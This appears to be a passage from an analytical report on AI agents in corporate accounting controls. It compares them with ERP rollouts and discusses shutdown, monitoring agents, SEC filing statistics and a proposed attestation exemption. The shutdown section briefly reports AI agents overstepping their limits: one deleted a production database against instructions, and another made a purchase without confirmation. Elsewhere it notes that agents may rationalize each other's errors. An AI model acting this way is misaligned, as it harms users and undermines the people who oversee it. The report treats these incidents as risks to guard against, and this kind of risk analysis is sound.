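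Inconsistency makes errors easier to find. Suppose the bracket buyer's agent decides a certain kind of difficult invoice correctly 90 percent of the time, and the firm has it decide each one three times independently. All three decisions will be right for 72.9 percent of these invoices and wrong for 0.1 percent. The decisions will disagree on the other 27 percent, which a person must then review. Undetected errors fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

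Running an agent several times and comparing its answers catches errors only if they are random. If the agent misreads a discount clause the same way every time, the answers will match and the firm won't detect the mistake. If the strongest agents mostly fail by misreading, repeated runs will help less than they would if errors were random. An independent source, such as a warehouse recount or a fixed calculation, is a better check on that kind of error.

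### Agents that arrive in small steps

Much of the danger in an ERP rollout comes from changing everything at once on the go-live date. A firm can adopt agents gradually, starting with one supplier, comparing the agent's work with its staff's for a month, and going back if the results are bad. The ERP system keeps running underneath, so the firm can still ship goods and close its books. A failure as sudden as Revlon's or Tennant's is therefore much less likely.

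But a go-live date also makes people prepare. The project team knows when to finish testing, and the auditor can compare controls before and after. SEC staff cite a new information system as an example of a change in controls that a company may have to disclose, so management has a reason to examine it closely. Raising an agent's limit from $1,000 to $5,000 doesn't come with a go-live date, so it doesn't prompt the same preparation.

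Suppose that in January the bracket buyer starts letting its agent clear blocked invoices of up to $1,000, which total $200,000 a month. Nothing seems to go wrong, so the payables manager raises the limit in April and again in September, and by then the agent clears $6 million a month without review. If the agent overpays by 2 percent throughout, the loss grows from a yearly rate of $48,000 to one of $1.44 million, although the firm never decided to install a system that could lose that much.

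The firm could create its own equivalent of a go-live date by setting a threshold in advance. For example, it could require a full test, a new risk assessment and an updated manual before the agent's unreviewed spending passes $1 million a month. That rule would have stopped the increases until the firm had updated its controls.

A trigger doesn't help with agents the firm doesn't know about. KPMG warns that when employees can create agents, it becomes hard to keep a complete inventory with a clear owner for each. ERP systems have a mild version of this problem because staff keep spreadsheets outside the system. Someone has to copy a spreadsheet's figures into the ledger, but an agent with an employee's access can do that itself.

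### Models that change and errors that many firms share

A vendor can change a model while a firm is still repairing the control that depends on it. Suppose the bracket buyer repairs its agent's handling of short deliveries, and its auditor wants eight weeks of records before judging the control effective. The firm also needs four weeks to test each new version of the model. If the vendor replaces the model every sixteen weeks, the firm has enough time for both. If the vendor replaces it every ten weeks and withdraws the old one at once, only six weeks remain after each round of testing, so the firm never collects eight weeks of records on one version.

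Relying on an earlier test, the auditor's usual shortcut for automated controls, also works badly for AI agents. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor deciding whether to do this should consider whether the control corresponds to a defined program, whether the application is stable, and whether there is a reliable record of when programs changed. According to the standard, the approach can work especially well for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code. Customers also can't alter a model that runs on the vendor's computers, but the vendor can.

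Even for stable software, the auditor has to repeat the test eventually. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) reported that three years is generally considered an appropriate interval. Few firms will run the same AI model for that long. KPMG adds that an agent directing other agents may be free to choose the model for each task. Two invoices on the same day could then go through different models, and testing one model would reveal little about the other.

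Cloud ERP systems have some of this problem too, and testing each update against a fixed set of cases helps with both kinds of system. A new model may also fix the fault. If the vendor's next version reads delivery notes correctly, the bracket buyer doesn't have to design a repair, though it still has to show that the control works.

Another difference is that agents sharing a model can make the same misreading in many places at once. KPMG contrasts such agents with a team of people, whose different perspectives act as a check on each other. Suppose one agent gets 90 of 9,000 invoices wrong, and a second reviews them all and catches 90 percent of the errors, so nine get through. If both agents run on the same model and misread the same clause, all 90 could get through. KPMG also warns that one agent may accept or even rationalize another's mistake, since checking it may not be part of its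 task.

Losses too small to be material at any one firm can also add up across firms. If 300 manufacturers each lost $1 million a year because the same model misread a common delivery form, the total would be $300 million, but no single loss would be material if each firm's threshold were $5 million.

Firms that run the same ERP package also share its code, so a bug in a popular package can reach all of them. But the vendor can usually find the faulty lines, release a fix and identify the affected transactions. When an AI model misreads a form, nobody can trace the error to a faulty line. Using different models would make firms safer only if the models make different mistakes, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Rabanser and colleagues found that the leading developers' models had similar overall reliability, but two models with the same score can fail on different invoices.

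One advantage of a shared error is that the first firm to find it can warn the others, if it is willing to admit the problem.

### Switching an agent off

A firm that regrets its new ERP system can rarely go back to the old one. By the second week, the old system is missing records of hundreds of deliveries and payments, and the staff have new jobs. To switch off an agent, an administrator may only need to remove its access. The ERP system and its records stay in place, and people can start clearing invoices again the same day.

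The strongest reason to expect faster repairs than in the ERP record is that a firm can switch off an agent and return to manual work, but this depends on having enough people left. If the agent handles 9,000 invoices a month and a person needs ten minutes for each, doing the work by hand takes 1,500 hours, or about ten full-time employees. A firm that kept three would fall behind by about 6,300 invoices a month. Faced with a choice between late payments and a faulty agent, most firms would probably leave the agent on while they looked for a fix.

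Switching an agent off also does not undo what it has already done. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A shutdown a minute later would have been too late in both cases. The bracket buyer would still have to check every delivery record its agent had changed, and possibly ask suppliers for refunds.

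KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) suggests that boards should ask whether management has identified and tested ways to override and shut down its agents. There seem to be no figures on how many firms have done so. A useful test would be to switch the agent off for a week in an ordinary month and have staff do its work. If they can't, the firm should not rely on being able to shut the agent down in an emergency.

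### AI as a tester of controls

ERP systems mostly enforce controls, while agents can also test them. KPMG describes agents that review transactions throughout the accounting close, compare them with company policy and flag controls that may not be working. This could help firms find faults sooner.

The best evidence that monitoring helps predates AI agents by many years. *Examining the Potential Benefits of Internal Control Monitoring Technology* (Masli, Peters and colleagues, 2010) linked the use of such technology to fewer material weaknesses and smaller increases in audit fees. Firms that buy monitoring tools may already be more careful about controls, which would explain at least some of the difference. Because of its age, the study supports the general idea of monitoring with software more than any particular agent.

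Agents could extend monitoring to checks that nobody could write as rules. If 45 of the agent's 9,000 monthly invoices are wrong, the bracket buyer's staff would have to check about 600 at random to be fairly sure of finding even one error, and on average they would find three. A monitoring agent could compare all 9,000 with the delivery photos. If it caught 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the correct invoices, staff would have about 126 invoices to check, roughly a fifth as many, and 36 of them would be wrong.

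Those detection rates are guesses, and they would be much worse if the monitoring agent ran on the same model as the agent it checks. A firm would also need to test the monitoring agent occasionally, for example by planting invoices with known errors and counting how many it flags. With such tests, monitoring is probably the difference that most favors agents, because it can reduce harm from both old and new control problems.

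### How likely each ERP problem is to recur

Rushed adoption is likely to recur with AI agents, though mostly in a milder form. Agents are cheap to try and easy to enable, and firms want the savings. The software company that He and colleagues studied had an explicit output target, and human review fell behind within a year. Starting small and being able to reverse changes easily should keep most failures small. The firms at greatest risk are probably those that give an agent more authority because nothing seems to have gone wrong, without checking whether they would have detected a failure.

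Rushed adoption would be more likely to cause serious harm if firms cut staff early. The ERP record has stronger evidence that a shortage of capable people causes damage than that haste does. A firm that uses an agent to save on salaries may lose the people who know what a normal invoice looks like.

Documentation lag is the most likely of the three. The model, its instructions, its data sources and its limits can all change in the same month, so a manual could fall behind even faster than it does with cloud software. It helps that an agent's instructions are themselves a written procedure and that another agent could draft updates. But the instructions only describe what the firm wants the agent to do. If the agent handles short deliveries differently, the firm has no accurate record of its actual practice, which is the most important thing to document, and this can happen without anyone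 editing anything.

Missing evidence need not be as common a problem as outdated procedures, because software can record every step an agent takes. Firms could keep better evidence than they did with ERP systems if they turn on detailed logging before the agent does any real work.

Slow remediation is about as likely as not to carry over from ERP systems to AI agents. A fault in the agent itself should usually be quicker to fix than a fault in an ERP system, because the firm can narrow the agent's access or hand the task back to a person while it works on a solution. But Klamm and colleagues found that problems with senior management, training and the IT control environment most strongly predicted continuing weaknesses, and agents don't solve any of those. Frequent model changes could also make it take longer to show that a repair works.

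The bracket buyer would need only an afternoon to remove its agent's permission to edit delivery records. Identifying which of the year's records the agent had changed wrongly would take longer, because the brackets are already in finished products and can't be recounted.

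## Whether AI-related control failures would show up in company filings

If hundreds of companies had problems with AI agents changing records that other controls depend on, anyone watching annual reports for a rise in material weaknesses would probably miss it unless the rise was very large. The number of companies reporting IT weaknesses already varies by dozens from year to year, and a company that reports one doesn't have to mention that an agent caused it.

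### How large a rise would stand out

KPMG's yearly studies give the base rates. The last column below is the number of companies multiplied by the share that cited an IT problem.

| Study year | Companies with a material weakness | Share of annual reports | Share citing IT | Companies citing IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 139 | 4% | 31% | 43 |
| 2022 | 226 | 6% | 40% | 90 |
| 2023 | 262 | 7% | 52% | 136 |
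| 2024 | 311 | 9% | 54% | 168 |
| 2025 | 238 | 7% | 58% | 138 |

In the 2025 study, about 138 of 3,307 companies, or 4.2 percent, reported an IT weakness. KPMG's 58 percent does not look unusual, since Deloitte found a technology component at 61 percent of companies that disclosed weaknesses over a twelve-month period.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a third of the 3,307 companies, about 1,100, use agents in core processes, and that this raises their rate of IT weaknesses by half. At the usual rate of 4.2 percent, 46 of them would have reported an IT weakness without agents. The agents would add 23, raising the total across all the companies from 138 to 161.

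An increase of 23 is smaller than every yearly change in the last column, which rose by 47, 46 and 32 and then fell by 30. The number of companies with any material weakness fell by 73 between the 2024 and 2025 studies. A rise in the IT count from 138 to 161 would give readers no particular reason to suspect agents.

Both assumptions are guesses. A KPMG survey released in May (KPMG 2026) found that 93 percent of US companies will be deploying or scaling AI in their finance functions within 18 months, but that includes pilots and tools that only produce drafts. The table below therefore uses adoption rates from a tenth to two thirds of companies. Each cell shows how many more companies would report an IT weakness.

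| Companies using agents in core processes | Their IT weakness rate rises by half | It doubles | It triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| A third | 23 | 46 | 92 |
| Two thirds | 46 | 92 | 184 |

Only three of the nine results exceed 47, the largest yearly change on record. In the other six, the extra cases could easily go unnoticed among changes unrelated to agents.

If the count starts rising again, people may also blame agents for a trend that began before most finance departments had any. The count more than tripled between 2021 and 2025, and KPMG attributes the growing IT share partly to companies having more systems in scope. If some firms use agents to test their controls and report fewer weaknesses as a result, that decrease could offset failures at other firms in the total.

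No public list shows which companies use AI agents, so researchers cannot compare their filings with those of other companies. If such a list existed, the sample would be large enough to detect a gap like the one in the illustration, where 6.3 percent of about 1,100 companies with agents report an IT weakness, compared with 4.2 percent of about 2,200 companies without them. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in a hundred. The comparison would need the same care as the ERP studies, because companies that adopt agents early may differ from the others in size or profits.

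KPMG's figures also seem to leave out most of the weaknesses at small companies. The SEC's proposed rule *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) gives rates by company size. In recent years, about 5 percent of large accelerated filers (companies with at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors) reported ineffective controls, compared with 16 percent of accelerated filers, the next class down, and 42 percent of the smallest companies. Multiplying those rates by the number of companies in each class gives roughly 1,500 companies reporting ineffective controls, about a quarter of the total. For the two larger classes alone, the rate is about 8 percent, close to KPMG's 7, so KPMG's data probably include few of the smallest companies.

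A rise in control failures caused by agents would be especially hard to see among those small companies. More than two thirds of those with ineffective controls in 2024 had also reported ineffective controls in each of the previous three years. If an agent caused a new fault at one of them, the number of companies with weaknesses would stay the same. Counting individual weaknesses would capture the new fault, but that count varies even more from year to year. In KPMG's data it fell from 724 to 507 in a single year.

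### No label for AI, and a long delay

Companies describe a material weakness in their own words, and no rule requires them to name the technology behind it. In one filing that KPMG quotes, the company blames automated controls in "certain tools or applications involved in the transformation and ingestion" of data from outside processors. A reader can't tell whether those tools were scripts, ordinary software or an AI model.

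If the bracket buyer had to report its agent's changes to delivery records, it could accurately describe them as a failure of segregation of duties, excessive access rights or weak inventory controls, without mentioning AI. A researcher who searched filings for "agent" would miss the case and find thousands of references to transfer agents, the firms that keep lists of shareholders. A search for "AI" would mostly turn up companies describing their products or risks.

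Audit Analytics, the database behind KPMG's counts, could add a code for AI. But its analysts work from the text of the filings, so they could use the code only where a company had chosen to disclose the cause.

Weaknesses also take a long time to become public. Suppose the bracket buyer's agent starts changing delivery counts in September 2026. In its March 2027 annual report, the company concludes that its controls are effective. A warehouse manager discovers the problem in August 2027, and the company discloses a material weakness in its next annual report, in March 2028. KPMG's study of fiscal years ending by June 2025 came out in 2026, so on the same schedule this case would enter KPMG's statistics in 2029.

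That delay would not be unusual. Rice and Weber found that most companies that later restated their accounts had not reported their weak controls when they first published the wrong figures. Restatements take so long to arrive that the SEC left 2024 out of its table of restatement rates and cautioned that the 2023 figures were probably too low.

In February 2026, Kyndryl, a New York technology services company, delayed a quarterly report while it reviewed how it managed its cash. According to CFO Dive (2026), a trade publication, it expected to report material weaknesses for the quarter the report covered, the two quarters before it and the fiscal year that ended in March 2025. Investors therefore learned of a weakness in that fiscal year more than ten months after the year ended. Kyndryl did not restate its accounts.

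Some agent failures may never become public, because agents are easy to restrict and the year-end assessment can omit a weakness that a company has already repaired. A firm that discovers a faulty ERP role in September may still be rebuilding it in December, but it could hand a faulty agent's work back to staff at once and collect three months of evidence that its controls work before year-end. The quick repair is good for the firm and its investors, but filings could understate agent failures by more than they understated ERP failures.

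### The cost of disclosing a weakness

Deciding whether a gap is a material weakness often takes judgment, and the consequences of disclosing one may influence that judgment. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) looked for penalties that might push companies to report their weaknesses on time.

One study found no evidence that companies restating their accounts were more likely to face penalties if they had not disclosed their weak controls beforehand. Companies that had disclosed them fared worse, perhaps because their managers could no longer claim not to have known about the problems.

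The study covered only companies that had restated their accounts. A company that reports a weakness and never restates avoids the extra lawsuits, so the results do not mean that disclosure is a bad choice on average. The companies that warned investors may also have had worse problems in ways the researchers could not measure. But costs such as higher audit fees begin as soon as a company reports a weakness, even if it never restates, and a manager deciding whether to report a doubtful case would count those too.

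The same incentive would apply to agents, perhaps more strongly. A finance chief could plausibly claim not to have known that an agent was editing delivery records, especially if nobody kept an inventory of agents. Detailed logs would weaken that claim, so a firm that worried more about lawsuits than errors might prefer to keep fewer of them, although it would then struggle to prove that its controls worked.

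The three researchers want stricter enforcement. According to the American Accounting Association's account of the study, they note that federal law already prohibits untrue statements about material facts, and they think this covers a company's report on its controls. They concede that enforcement would be difficult because assessing controls takes so much judgment. A company that wrongly rated a faulty agent as a significant deficiency could usually argue for that rating.

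### The SEC's proposal to exempt more companies from attestation

Auditor attestation limits how far managers can follow these incentives, because the outside auditor publishes its own opinion. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from attestation. The requirement now generally applies to companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors, except those with low revenue and many that went public recently. Under the proposal, it would apply only to companies that have had at least $2 billion of such shares for two years in a row and have filed reports for at least five years.

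The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would become exempt, about 60 percent of those now subject to attestation. The bracket buyer would be one of them if its outside shareholders held $900 million of its stock. The companies that would still need attestation account for about 93.5 percent of the market's value by this measure, which is one of the main reasons the SEC thinks investors would remain protected.

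The strongest argument for the change is cost. The SEC estimated in 2019 that attestation cost a company about $210,000 a year. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, studied 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found a median increase in audit fees of about $219,000. At the 2019 figure, the 1,596 companies would save about $335 million a year in total. The SEC expects the true cost to be higher because these companies are larger. Its estimate of $1.9 billion a year in savings covers the whole proposal, including shorter disclosures about executive pay.

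The SEC also hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. The number of companies reporting on the forms for domestic filers fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The research the SEC reviewed is mixed on whether regulation explains much of that decline, since acquisitions and easier access to private capital could also explain it.

According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* (2026), management at the newly exempt companies would still have to assess the controls every year, evaluate material changes to them and certify its responsibility for them. The auditor would still examine the accounts and would have to report any material weakness it found in writing to management and the audit committee, but it would no longer have to look for weaknesses by testing the controls for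 a separate opinion.

Critics mostly accept that the current categories are too complicated but object to the size of the exemption. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, argued in a comment letter that Congress designed the lighter rules for new companies to be temporary, while the proposal would make them the permanent default for any company below the threshold. He also questioned whether the SEC has the legal authority to exempt most public companies from rules that Congress wrote for public companies.

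The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) connects the exemption to AI, arguing that confidence in controls matters more as companies put AI into financial reporting and that technology controls are already a common source of material weaknesses. The center represents audit firms, which the SEC expects could lose revenue under the proposal. Its point about AI is still reasonable, because few finance managers have experience testing an agent.

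A 2011 study by the SEC's staff concluded that auditors' testing had generally led to the disclosure of deficiencies that management had not disclosed. But a more recent study found no significant change in the weaknesses that management reported or in the quality of the accounts after the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue from this testing in 2020. The recent study is the better guide because it tested an actual exemption under current auditing standards. However, its companies were smaller than most of those in the new proposal, and few of them probably had agents changing their records.

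The exemption would also make it harder to detect any effect of agents on reported weaknesses. Of the 1,596 companies, 964 are large accelerated filers and 632 are accelerated filers. At the SEC's rates of 5 and 16 percent, about 149 of them report ineffective controls each year. If 58 percent of those involve IT, about 87 companies report IT weaknesses. If managers working without attestation missed one in five of these, there would be about 17 fewer reports, enough to hide most of the 23 that agents added in the earlier illustration.

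The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real share is hard to estimate. Where auditor attestation is required, managers and auditors report nearly identical rates of ineffective controls. But the SEC points out that each side learns what the other has found, so we can't tell from the matching rates how many weaknesses managers would have found alone.

The proposal would also let exempt companies leave risk factors out of their reports, and many companies now mention AI there. The SEC's separate proposal for half-yearly reporting would delay disclosure of changes in controls. If the bracket buyer gave its agent new powers in January and considered the change material, it would now have to disclose it by mid-May. With half-yearly reports, the disclosure might not come until mid-August.

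The comment period on the exemption closed on July 20, 2026. The SEC had not adopted the rule by the end of October and does not appear to have done so by early December. The proposal gives no effective date. Once a final rule took effect, a qualifying company could use the exemption in its next filing, so attestation could end at many companies in the same years they start relying on agents.

### Measures that would reveal a rise sooner

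Several measures would be faster or more sensitive than the yearly count of companies with weaknesses, though each has gaps.

- **First-time IT weaknesses.** The latest edition of the Audit Analytics review that Whalen and Manyak wrote in 2020 found that 76 percent of the adverse management reports in 2025 were repeats. If the same were true of KPMG's 138 companies, only about 33 would be new cases, and 23 more would be a rise of about 70 percent. KPMG's companies probably repeat less often, so the real contrast would be smaller, but still much clearer than in the full count.
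- **Late filings.** A company that can't file on time has to notify the SEC and give a reason. Only 2 percent of large accelerated filers and 7 percent of accelerated filers miss the initial deadline for their annual reports, so an increase would be noticeable within weeks. Kyndryl's delay came about a week before it disclosed its weaknesses. But companies file late for many reasons, and the notice may not mention an agent.
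- **Disclosed changes in controls.** Researchers could search quarterly reports for companies that describe an agent as a material change to ICFR. This would provide part of the missing list of companies that use agents, although each company decides for itself what is material.
- **Audit inspections.** The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies serious enough to list in the main part of its report in 8 of the 64 KPMG audits it reviewed in 2025. If inspectors recorded whether each deficiency involved an agent, they could see auditors struggling before any client restated. The PCAOB cautions that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company has an undisclosed weakness.
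- **Significant deficiencies.** An agent that overpays by $1 million a year at a firm with a $5 million threshold is more likely to cause one of these, which the firm need not publish, than a material weakness. Large audit firms could publish anonymous totals, with a label for agents, without identifying any client.

The earliest evidence of control failures is inside the companies. Suppose the bracket buyer's agent handles 9,000 invoices a month and its error rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75 percent after a model update. A firm that checked every invoice against the delivery photos would find about 90 errors in the two months before the update and 135 in the two months after, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A firm that checked only 600 invoices a month would find about three errors a month before the update and four or five afterwards, and would need more than a year to be reasonably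 sure that anything had changed.
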